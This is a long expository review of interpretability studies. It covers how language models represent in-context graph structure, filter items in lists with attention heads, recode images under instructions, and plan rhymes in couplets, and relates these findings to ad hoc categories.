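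The random graph comes closer to a new grouping. Its relations cut across taxonomic categories, as the apple and the orange show, and they become clearer with more context, loosely like ad hoc categories, which become more stable with use. But a walk on a grid has no goal. The grid also doesn't separate members from non-members, since it includes all 16 words, and no word is a better example than another. The model picks up the relations from hundreds of examples, whereas a person can work out what to save from a burning house after a single description of the situation.

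### Copying and averaging

The map may also have a much simpler explanation. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, points out that a model can continue the walk without representing the grid. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. The walk only moves between neighbours, so this rule always gives a valid answer.

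Language models can do this kind of copying with induction circuits, which combine two types of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the activation for the next one, so the activation for "bird" records that "apple" came before it. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to "bird" because it followed the earlier "apple", and raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

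Park and colleagues had considered copying. They calculated how well a model would do if it could name a valid neighbour as soon as the current word had appeared once before. With n words on the map and a context of l words, the chance of this is about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

With 16 words, a perfect copier that needs one example would reach 96 percent accuracy after 50 words of context, while Llama needs about a thousand to reach 90 percent. Llama's accuracy also rises slowly at first and then quickly, unlike the curve predicted for the copier. These results rule out such a copier, and a second calculation rules out one that needs two examples. They don't rule out attention heads that copy unreliably at first and improve as examples accumulate.

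Arditi tested the copying explanation by switching off the heads involved:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about .90 | clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about .40 | clear |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about .30 | disrupted |

Switching off 32 random heads only lowered the figure to about .85. In the second row, the grid survived but the model lost most of its ability to continue the walk, so a clear map is evidently not enough for good predictions.

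The third row suggests where the map comes from. A previous-token head mixes information about the preceding word into the current activation, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for "apple" therefore contains a bit of each of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector eᵢ and computing

new eᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over all neighbours j of word i

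The random vectors showed no pattern, but after this single step, their first two components formed a clear grid. Neighbours end up close together because they are built from some of the same vectors, and nothing in the calculation represents the grid as a whole. Activations from the real model are consistent with this explanation. When "math" followed "plane", the activation for "math" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

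This is a strong objection to treating the map as a concept the model has built, but it is incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence, so simple averaging should produce the grid much earlier than it appears. Real heads also transform the information they copy, which the calculation leaves out. Arditi acknowledges both problems and notes that the analysis covers only the four-by-four grid. Park and colleagues' experiment with moved activations also suggests that the map, whatever produces it, has some influence on the next word.

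### Evidence for more than copying

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for a case where copying would give different results from learning the structure. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid with stretches of walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. They argue that copying and averaging would blend the two maps into one. When the two kinds of walk were mixed equally, they instead found a grid along some directions of the activations and a ring along others at right angles to them.

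The evidence for two separate maps comes mainly from plots. In a related test with the ring alone, the researchers also calculated a normalised version of the energy, where lower values mean a closer match. It rose from .785 early in the context to .828 later, a slightly worse match, even though the ring became easier to see.

They also used activation patching, running the model on a grid walk and a ring walk that ended on the same word and copying the final activation from the grid run into the ring run. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours. It also raised the scores of grid steps that had never occurred in the ring run, which the researchers take as evidence against pure copying. That seems too strong, because the grid run had probably contained those steps. Its late activations could already hold a prediction that the model had made by copying,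 and the patch would then transfer that prediction to the ring run.

Steering gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers computed the average difference between grid and ring activations and added it, at five times its normal size, to activations in new ring walks. This moved the model's preference 45 percent of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to carry some general information about which map applies. Steering had much less effect on steps that had not occurred in the context, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both copying and some knowledge of the structure.

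The best evidence against word-by-word copying comes from an experiment in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed 16 categories, such as animals, food and transportation, on a hidden grid and gave each category four words. They generated text by moving between neighbouring categories and showing one of the category's four words, chosen at random, at each step. They left out certain word pairs altogether. If animals and food were neighbours, for instance, the text might never go from "dog" to "bread", although it often went from other animals to other foods.

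After a long context, Gemma-2-27B clearly favoured valid words even at these missing steps, though by less than at steps it had seen before. A rule that copies only what followed "dog" cannot produce this result, but a looser rule that predicts the kind of word that has followed animals in general could. The model would then have generalised by learning new links between categories it already knew, without forming a new category.

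Hosseini and colleagues also measured how the activations move from word to word. If xₖ is the activation for the k-th word and vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ is the step to the next one, the bend in the path is the angle

cₖ = arccos( (vₖ₊₁ · vₖ) / (‖vₖ₊₁‖ ‖vₖ‖) )

An angle of zero means that the path continues in a straight line, which could make the next activation easier to predict. On grid walks, as the context grew, paths in the middle layers became straighter and the scores of valid neighbours rose, with a correlation of .99 over five context lengths. The missing steps showed the same change. But when the model learned from question-and-answer examples, such as countries and their capitals, the path became straighter only in the fixed formatting before the answer, not at the answer itself. Models seem to adapt to context in several ways, so a method that detects a new structure in walks may miss one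 that the model builds from a request. The study did not test whether altering the paths affected the output.

### Whether a model can use the new arrangement

An ad hoc category is made to be used, so it matters whether a model can use a map for more than taking the next step. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In one condition, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished answer, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the same walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's reply, which had to start with the next word. The models did well in the first condition and struggled in the second, although the map was just as clear in their activations.

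In a second task, the models had to apply a rule to the map. After the walk, the prompt gave examples that each paired a word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to do the same for a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40 percent. When the prompt also gave the coordinates of every word, some models got more than 75 percent right, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The map was also less clear in the activations for the words in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that researchers can find them but the model does not use them for the task.

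GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better on the same kind of task when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt included the coordinates. In these experiments, a model could pick up a new arrangement from context and still be unable to use it unless the prompt described it explicitly. Stronger models released since then may do better.

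### Inferring a rule that has changed

In the graph experiments, the model gets no reward for its answers. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, added one. In each round, the model reads a nonsense word such as "baf", "teq", "zir" or "dru" and chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. At some point, without warning, the correct choice for every word switches. A player who realises that the whole rule has changed can make one mistake with "baf" and then get "teq" right on the first try, while a player who learned each word separately would have to relearn them one at a time.

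People did this more often than models, and larger models more often than smaller ones. In sessions where models did switch, their accuracy recovered to about 80 percent on the next round. Zeng and Wang compared the activations from these sessions with those from sessions where models seemed to relearn each word. They trained a probe to identify the rule in force using rounds with two of the words, then tested it on rounds with the other two. The probe was right 85 percent of the time in sessions where models switched and 75 percent of the time in sessions where they seemed to relearn each word. Probes for the identity of the word were almost perfect in both. Switching was therefore associated with a representation of the rule that carried over between words, and this representation was strongest in the higher layers.

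Two further experiments suggest that this representation matters for behaviour. Training open models on similar tasks raised the share of successful sessions from 16 to 76 percent and made the representation of the rule more consistent. The researchers also trained models only to keep certain differences between activations parallel. For example, a change of rule should shift the activations in the same direction whatever the response and reward. The share of successful sessions rose to 43 percent, even though these models were not trained to predict the right choice. The training had little effect when applied only to the lower layers. The researchers had to label each round by rule, response and reward, so some of the gain may come from pointing the model to the information it needed rather than from the parallel arrangement.

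Of the experiments with new material, this one comes closest to testing a category that serves a goal, because the model has to use what it infers to earn a reward. But reversing every answer does not regroup the words. If "baf" and "teq" both required "left" before the switch, both require "right" after it. Researchers could make a small change to the design and use a second rule that groups "baf" with "zir" instead. They could then check whether the activations for "baf" move towards those for "zir" before the model has had any feedback on the pair.

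## How a model picks out the items that serve a purpose

In the experiments with hidden maps and switched rules, models had to work out an arrangement from many examples. A person with a goal, by contrast, usually already knows what they need and looks through the things at hand for ones that fit. The simplest version of this task for a language model is to find the fruit in a prompt that lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen.

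Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, studied how Llama-70B, an open model with 80 layers, finds the items in a list that meet a condition. They compare the process to "filter", a standard programming function that takes a list and a predicate (a yes-or-no test for each item) and returns the items that pass. Barsalou's traveller from Glasgow does the same when picking out the places that a train can reach. If a model has a general way of applying predicates, it might be able to apply "worth saving from a fire" just as it applies "is a fruit".

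### Filter heads

Llama-70B picks out the matching item mostly with a small set of attention heads in its middle layers, which the researchers call filter heads. Because the list comes before the question, the model has already computed a key for each item, containing information about what the item is, when it reaches the question. At the end of the prompt, each filter head computes a query that encodes the predicate, such as "is this a fruit?". The peach's key matches this query best, so the head attends mainly to the peach and passes on information about it.

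Attention to the right item does not prove that a head affects the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with activation patching, in three runs:

1. In the source run, the model reads a list and a request for the fruit. The researchers store the queries from the end of the prompt.
2. In the destination run, the model reads a different list, such as a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone, and a request for the vehicle. It answers "scooter".
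3. In the patched run, the model reads the destination prompt again, but the researchers replace the queries of the filter heads with the stored ones.

If the stored queries hold the test "is this a fruit?", the model should now answer "peach". It cannot simply copy the source answer, because the two lists have no items in common. The causality score is the share of trials in which the patch works:

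causality = (trials in which the item that fits the source request becomes the most probable item in the list) / (all trials)

Patching one head at a time often had too little effect, because other heads made up for the change. The researchers therefore trained an on-off switch for every head, rewarding combinations that made the model choose the right item and penalising large ones. This left 79 heads, fewer than 2 percent of the total. A high score on object types is partly a result of this selection, so the scores on other kinds of question are a better test of how general the heads are. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with Google's Gemma-27B:

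| What the question asks for | Causality, Llama-70B | Causality, Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A type of object, such as a fruit | .863 | .824 |
| A person's profession | .836 | .770 |
| The country of a landmark | .576 | .410 |
| A person's nationality | .504 | .305 |
| A word that rhymes | .041 | .018 |

The heads worked almost as well for finding an actor as for finding a fruit, though the researchers had selected them using only objects. The same number of randomly chosen heads scored zero. The selected heads did clearly worse at finding rhymes. The trials included only questions that the model answered correctly without a patch, so it must find rhymes in some other way.

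Several controls support the view that the queries encode a general test. Causality was still .80 when the source list contained no fruit, which is evidence against the possibility that a query stores a particular fruit, such as "plum", and matches the peach because the two are alike. In Gemma-27B, queries from a prompt in one language also worked in prompts in another, with scores between .76 and .85 for every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai.

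The head evidently finds the fruit through its key. In one set of trials, the researchers patched in the query for "fruit" and also swapped the keys of the peach and an unrelated item, such as the watch. The model then chose the unrelated item 78 percent of the time.

The model also depends on these heads for this task. When the researchers stopped them from reading the prompt, accuracy fell from 100 to 22.5 percent, compared with 99.6 percent when they did the same to random heads. The model relied on filter heads much less for some other tasks that use a category, such as counting the vehicles in a list or saying whether it contains a kitchen appliance. Blocking the heads selected for each task left accuracy at about 90 percent for counting and 99 percent for the kitchen appliance question.

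### The property has to be there already

Llama-70B answers the nationality questions correctly 99 percent of the time, so wrong answers don't explain the low scores for nationality. One explanation is that the model retrieves a profession from the name "Jet Li" more readily than a nationality, so the key for the name contains less for the query to match. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction before the list to recall the nationality of the people in it, which raised causality from .504 to .625. A similar instruction for landmarks raised it from .576 to .670.

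This could be a serious problem for ad hoc categories, which often depend on uses that nobody thinks of until they need them. If a model reads "basketball" before it learns that a ship is sinking, the key for that word may contain little about floating, so even a perfect query would have little to match. Filter heads should therefore work worse for unusual uses than for familiar kinds. This prediction follows from the results on nationality, but nobody has tested it.

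A new goal may also combine several conditions. To see whether predicates can be combined, the researchers added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle" and patched the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. The model chose the item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 65 percent of trials. The reason is simple arithmetic, with k as an item's key:

(q_fruit + q_vehicle) · k = q_fruit · k + q_vehicle · k

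An item scores well if its key matches either part of the combined query, but an item that matched both would score higher. The sum is therefore more like "as many of these as possible" than a strict "either". The experiment could not distinguish the two, because nothing is both a fruit and a vehicle. The difference matters for a goal such as packing a suitcase, because a sum of the queries for "small", "light" and "essential" could favour a pebble, which is small and light but useless. The researchers also built the combined query themselves, so the result shows that the heads can use such a query, but not that the model would build one for a goal.

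### When the question comes first

When the request for the fruit comes before the list, Llama-70B is just as accurate, at 99.3 percent, but patching the queries has almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that in this case the model tests each item as it reads it and stores the result, which they call a match flag, in the item's activations. This resembles "eager" evaluation in programming, which computes a result as soon as possible, whereas "lazy" evaluation waits until the result is needed.

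To test for flags, the researchers first erased them by replacing the activations for each item with those for the same word in a neutral text with no question. The new activations still encoded what the item was, such as a peach, but not that the question asked for a fruit. Accuracy fell to 46 percent when the question came before the list. It stayed at 96 percent when the question came after, as one would expect if the model had not used flags in that case.

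The researchers then added the flag to a wrong item. For example, a prompt might ask for a vehicle from a list that includes a scooter and a pen. They replaced the activations for "pen" with those from a run on the same list that asked for office supplies, where the pen was the right answer. For every other item, they used activations from runs in which it was a wrong answer. They also replaced the state at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, with the state from a run that asked a third question. When they replaced that state in the early and middle layers, the model consistently chose the pen, which fitted neither the vehicle question nor the third one. When the question came after the list, swapping the items' activations made almost no difference.

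The two mechanisms can coexist. Queries taken from prompts with the question first still had a causality of .398 when the researchers patched them into prompts with the question last. So the model forms the query in both cases but relies on it mainly when it has been unable to set flags.

### Where to look for the grouping

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations for "peach" cannot depend on a question that comes later. If the list comes first, a probe on those activations may detect that a peach is a fruit, but no probe can detect that the peach is the answer to the question. That information first appears in the activations for the question or for later text. A researcher who examined only the items' activations would therefore wrongly conclude that the goal had no effect on how the model groups the items.

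The query is a better place to look in this case. The model computes it from the activation at the end of the prompt, so that activation must contain the condition in some form, although an SAE may not have a latent for it. The query contains the condition but not the members, so to find the members a researcher also has to look at the keys or at where the head attends.

If the goal comes first, the flags on the items show which ones belong. This is so in many practical cases, such as when an AI system receives a goal and then searches a house or a folder of files, because it already has the goal when it reads about each object. But a flag seems to reveal little about the reason for the choice. In the planting experiment, a flag that the pen had received as an office supply made the model choose the pen as a vehicle. The part of the flag that the model used must therefore have meant something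 like "this one", whatever the question was. A monitor that detected such a flag could show that the model had picked out the medicine cabinet, but not whether the goal was to protect the cabinet or empty it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also turned the queries into probes that need no training. For each class, such as animals or vehicles, they stored the query that one filter head computes when a prompt asks for that class. They then assigned any activation h to the class whose query matched it best:

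predicted class = the class with the largest value of q_class · (W_K h)

W_K is the matrix that the head uses to compute keys. The method worked well on 238 objects in 16 classes without the labels that an ordinary probe needs, because it uses the model's own test. For an ad hoc category, a researcher could store the query from a prompt about a fire and see which objects it matches. They would still need to know the goal to write the prompt, so the method could not reveal a purpose that nobody suspected.

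### How an instruction changes an image

Researchers can study the same mechanisms more cleanly in vision-language models, which take both images and text, because they can draw pictures in which they know the position, colour and shape of every object. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside the star. To answer, the model has to find the panel with the star and then read its letter.

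The researchers compared two runs with different questions and different arrangements of shapes, and patched a few attention heads at the word "star". Copying only the queries from the other run made the model look for that run's shape in the current image 81 percent of the time. Copying only the image's keys made it look for the star where the star was in the other image 83 percent of the time. Copying both made it choose the panel from the other run in 95 percent of cases. The queries therefore hold the request and the keys hold what is in each panel, as in Llama-70B's lists.

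The match happens at the word "star", several tokens before the answer. Other heads then carry the chosen panel's location to where the answer begins. A researcher who examined only the later state might learn which panel the model had chosen but not why. This location still affects the answer, so a patching experiment could succeed without touching the grouping.

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question before the image, which allows the question to change how the model processes the objects. They mainly used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and simple pictures of three coloured shapes. The questions were about how many shapes were red, whether there was a circle, or what was above the green square. They then used a probe to try to predict from each object's activations whether the question was about that object.

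The probe did little better than chance in the early layers and much better in the middle and later layers. When the researchers replaced the question with empty text, a description of every object in the picture, or a description of absent objects, the probe stayed at chance in every layer, so extra text alone was not enough to produce the mark.

To test whether the model uses the mark, the researchers compared an object's activations when the question was about that object with its activations when the question was not. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which they added to the activations of other objects. For example, in a picture with one green shape, adding the direction to a blue cross made the model count two green shapes. These interventions succeeded about 60 percent of the time for counting and almost always for the other two tasks. A direction from one task usually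 worked in the others, but the direction from questions about position worked poorly for counting. The directions also worked in photographs, although the researchers had computed them only from coloured shapes.

The researchers chose the layers and strengths that worked best, so the success rates show what the direction can do more than what it normally does. Random directions also sometimes made the model overlook an object, since almost any damage to its activations could do that. Making the model count an extra object is better evidence because it is harder to do by accident. The mark closely resembles the match flags in lists. Like them, it carries limited information, since the same mark works for "red", "circle" and "above the square" and so cannot encode which question was asked.

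### Stronger properties

Song and colleagues also found a change that depends on an object's properties. For each colour and shape, they averaged the activations of all objects that had it and subtracted the average for all objects. This gave a direction for each property, such as "red" or "heart", without using any text. They then measured how strongly each object's activations expressed its own colour and shape under different instructions.

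An instruction to focus on shape strengthened the directions for the objects' shapes and had little effect on those for their colours. An instruction to focus on colour did the opposite. If the question asked what was to the left of a blue square, the later layers strengthened the directions for the colour and shape of the object there, even though the question mentioned neither. Directions for colours and shapes that were not in the picture changed much less. This strengthening began several layers after a probe could first find the mark, which suggests that the model first finds the relevant object and then strengthens the directions for its properties.

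This resembles a finding from an imaging study that Truman and Kutas reviewed, in which people's attention changed their brain responses to animal clips. It would also fit Barsalou's account of typicality, in which the concept behind an ad hoc category gives weight only to the properties that matter for the goal. A model could use the same colour and shape features for every task and change only how strongly it represents each one. The purpose would then be visible only in the pattern of changes across many features.

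The evidence that the stronger properties affect answers is less direct. The researchers froze an object's activations from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could not change them. This reduced the model's preference for the correct colour or shape, even when they froze only the last few layers. But freezing blocks every later change, including changes to the mark, so this result alone doesn't show that the stronger colour or shape was responsible.

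### How much of the change is regrouping

An instruction can change a model's activations a great deal without regrouping anything. To separate the two, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with two different questions. One set had 1,920 short stories, and the questions asked either for the topic or for the emotion. For each story, they took the activation x at the last token of the prompt under the topic question and tried to predict the activation under the emotion question. They used a series of increasingly flexible formulas:

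| Type of change | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | move all stories by the same amount |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | also turn or mirror the whole arrangement and resize it evenly |
| Scaling by axis | b + (x − a)QD | also stretch some directions more than others |
| Affine map | b + (x − a)M | also mix directions with one another |
| Nonlinear map | b + g(x − a) | also bend the arrangement |

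Here a and b are vectors, c is a number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D stretches each axis by its own factor, M can be any matrix, and g is a small neural network. The researchers fitted each formula on some stories and tested it on others, using the same parameter values for every story.

The shift alone explained the largest share of the change. But a shift cannot regroup anything, because it leaves the distance between any two stories as it was:

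‖(x + b) − (y + b)‖ = ‖x − y‖

Two sad stories about different topics that were far apart under the topic question remain just as far apart after the shift. Rotation and uniform scaling don't help either, because they keep all distances in proportion. Bringing the sad stories together requires stretching some directions more than others. This helped somewhat in the experiments, but the affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement that the emotion question produced. A nonlinear map came slightly closer.

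The researchers also inserted the predicted activations into runs with the original question, changing one layer at a time. The shift alone made the answers more relevant to the new question, and each more flexible formula improved them further. So a model can begin to follow a new instruction before its activations at that layer show the matching groups. The shift may indicate which question to answer, with the grouping done in later layers. For an ad hoc category, a large difference between activations with and without a fire would therefore be poor evidence of a new grouping. A better measure is whether the dog and the photo album move closer together relative to the things left behind.

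These results describe the last token of a prompt, where the model has combined a whole story or image into one activation. The separate items in a list may behave differently. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations for a sentence with those at the last token of the prompt, using sentences that expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. An instruction before the sentence that named the five emotions hardly changed how well the sentence's activations separated them, but it improved the separation at the last token from about the eighth layer onwards. Worked examples improved the separation in both places.

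This result does not necessarily conflict with the flags that Llama-70B sets when a question comes first. Kirsanov and colleagues used models that had not been specially trained to follow instructions, and they measured how clearly the five emotions were separated, not whether the model had marked the sentences that fitted a request. They also averaged the activations over all the words in a sentence, so a small mark on one word could easily have disappeared. Their result is still a good reason to examine both the items and the end of the prompt, and to expect a difference between goals that a prompt states and goals that it demonstrates.

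### How close this comes to an ad hoc category

None of these studies asked a model to select items by a condition it had to put together for a goal. In the list experiments, "fruit" is a taxonomic category, and the other conditions were professions, nationalities, locations and rhymes, which are familiar properties that a model could have learned in training. The object types included bathroom items, kitchen appliances and office supplies, which people group partly by use. But these are established, named categories, and the researchers did not report scores for them separately. The studies of images and stories used properties such as colour, shape, position, topic, emotion and style.

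Sen Sharma and colleagues also plotted the attention of the same 79 heads for prompts beyond their main tasks. These prompts involved negation, logical deduction, arithmetic or finding the odd one out. The heads again attended to the right items, which suggests that they can handle conditions that have no ready-made name. These examples are only illustrations, because the researchers did not use patching to check whether the attention in them affected the answer.

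Two experiments used conditions that depend more on the situation than on what a thing is. In the work on images, the object above the green square might be a red heart in one picture and a blue triangle in the next, so the mark applies to objects of different colours and shapes. But each picture had only one such object, and the model did not have to work out why anyone would want it.

The other case comes from the programming tasks in which Sen Sharma and colleagues found goal states. A model had finished the first of three sub-tasks and was about to start the second. The researchers replaced the queries of 250 heads with those from a run in which the model had already finished the first two, and it skipped to the third about 57 percent of the time. When they used random heads, it did so about 3 percent of the time. The queries therefore carried some information about what remained to be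 done. Whether a sub-task still needs doing depends on the model's progress rather than on the nature of the sub-task. But the prompt had listed all the sub-tasks, so the model only had to keep track of them.

The experiments also reveal little about ideals. In the main list task, only one item was correct, so there was nothing to rank. A filter head could in principle rank members as well as separate them from non-members, because a query can match some keys more closely than others. For foods to eat on a diet, celery might match better than bread, and bread better than a doughnut. Researchers could compare these match scores with people's ratings of how well each food serves the goal, and with how much each food resembles the others in the list. If the scores followed the goal ratings and not the resemblance, they would reproduce the pattern that Barsalou found in people in 1985.

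## What has been found inside models that plan ahead

In the list experiments, models only had to apply one familiar condition at a time. In a rhyming poem, the last word of a line has to both rhyme and make sense. A poet who writes one word at a time without thinking ahead can easily reach the end of a line and find that no rhyme fits. Most research on planning inside language models therefore uses rhyming couplets.

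### Forward and backward planning

Researchers divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, a model represents a later word, or some property of it, before reaching that point in the text. In backward planning, that representation affects the words the model writes leading up to the planned word. For example, someone who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" might first write "like a starving" so that an animal can come next. This planning is latent when the model does it in its activations without writing it out.

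In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define a model as planning only if its representation of a word causes both the word itself and earlier text that prepares for it. They argue that both parts need causal evidence, because a probe could predict the later output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such a model needs no plan. They also describe how the first part, forward planning, could occur without the second. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it later writes the word, but it doesn't need to know about Austin to write the "is" in between.

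For ad hoc categories, the content of the plan also matters. Suppose a model has to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it starts the second line, it could represent any of these:

- a stored word, such as "rabbit", using the same feature that is active when it reads about rabbits
- a stored class, such as the words that rhyme with "grab it"
- a composed set, made up of the words that rhyme with "grab it" and would also make sense at the end of this poem.

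In the notation used earlier for the traveller from Glasgow, the composed set is

set = all words w for which rhymes(w) and fits(w) are both true

Only the set of words that fit both this rhyme and this scene would be an ad hoc category, because a model would have to build that combination for the occasion. A stored word, such as Inverness, is a single choice, and a model could arrive at it without representing the other options. A rhyme family is a category, but a model can learn it in advance from thousands of poems.

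### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the line about the carrot to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out how it produced this line, they used a cross-layer transcoder, which is closely related to an SAE. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input to the model's multi-layer perceptrons and predicts their output. Like an SAE, it uses a fixed dictionary, in this case with 30 million features. This let them trace how features contribute to one another and to the output.

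The trace from the final word, "rabbit", led back to the line break after "grab it", before the second line had begun. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. They also promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", so the planned word seemed to shape the middle of the line as well. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining at the last word to favour "rabbit".

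Interventions supported this. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and strengthened a "green" feature from a different poem, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

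These results are good evidence of forward and backward planning in one model, but it's unclear how often the model plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

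The plan in this experiment consists of stored words. The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. Injecting it into a poem whose first line ends in "fall" produced "And all the world is wet and green", which suits the rain in the poem but doesn't rhyme. A feature that stood for "a word that rhymes and fits" could not have this effect. One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature probably carries some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

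The two candidates at the line break, "rabbit" and "habit", could be the beginnings of a set, but the model reaches them by starting from the sound. This would explain why "habit" appears even though it has little to do with carrots. The tracing method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so if the model held a condition in its attention queries, as filter heads do, the method would not show how that condition selected anything.

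In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool turns an activation into a written description and a description back into an activation. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

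Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit worked by supplying new words, and the requirement to rhyme with the first line did not prevent this. As in the older model, the part of the plan that the researchers could change behaved like a short list of words.

### Planning or improvising

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) presents a test for planning that works on many kinds of text. An SAE latent must meet two conditions to count as part of a plan for a later word. First, its direction must favour that word, which the researchers check by converting the direction into scores for all possible tokens, as the model does with its final activation. Second, subtracting the direction at an early position must change the next token, change at least one word on the way to the target, and remove the target from the output. If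 a latent favours a word but matters only immediately before that word, the model is improvising.

The researchers gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No latent met both conditions. The latents behind "habit" included one group for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, as in "must" and "had to grab". Latents that favoured "habit" itself began to matter only at the last word. Their working hypothesis is that the model improvised, much as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to do. If so, it found a word that fit both the rhyme and the sense without ever representing the set of words that do.

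The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. The researchers examined 60 short programming tasks that it had solved and found that it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, it already represented the "1" that it would need later to refer to that element. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

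The evidence is less convincing in another case, where the model had to write a program to compute a tetrahedral number with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A latent favouring the "2" was active in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions, and suppressing it made the model write a different, incorrect program. It would be surprising if the model had planned the formula that early, and the intervention may have disturbed something else.

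The planned items were again stored tokens, such as "1", "2" and "sort". This is partly because the test's first condition requires each latent to favour one particular token. A representation of "words that rhyme and fit" might slightly favour dozens of words and so fail. The test can therefore show that a model planned a specific word, but a negative result is weak evidence that the model did not represent a composed set like this one.

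### Rhyme families in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for classes of words. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". For each family, they had a language model write 105 first lines. They used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. The vector for changing an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme is

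s = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct one without steering.

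This shows that a model can use a stored class as a plan. However, the method could hardly have found anything more specific, because averaging over 85 lines keeps what they share and cancels most of what is particular to each, including the scene the next line has to fit. It is still unknown whether the model normally combines the rhyme with the scene at this stage.

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had planned the second line to end in an "-ight" rhyme, the words "Soaring above bathed in a golden" should still lead to "light". All the models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and results with steering were similar.

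Some of this could be due to subject matter instead of planning. Many first lines that end in "night" are presumably about the night, so the second line may mention stars, which makes the word "bright" likely even without a plan to rhyme. A steering vector computed from such lines could encode that subject. Maar and colleagues have separate evidence for planning, from questions whose answer needs "a" or "an". Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it use "an" less and "a" more, before it had produced the noun.

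In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads seem to carry much of the plan from the first line of a couplet to the second. In four couplets, they accounted for 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they contribute much only at a few positions, usually late in the line. Different heads seem to matter for questions, so the model may not have one general mechanism for planning.

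### Whether the rhyme shapes the line

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Only the largest model did this reliably, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

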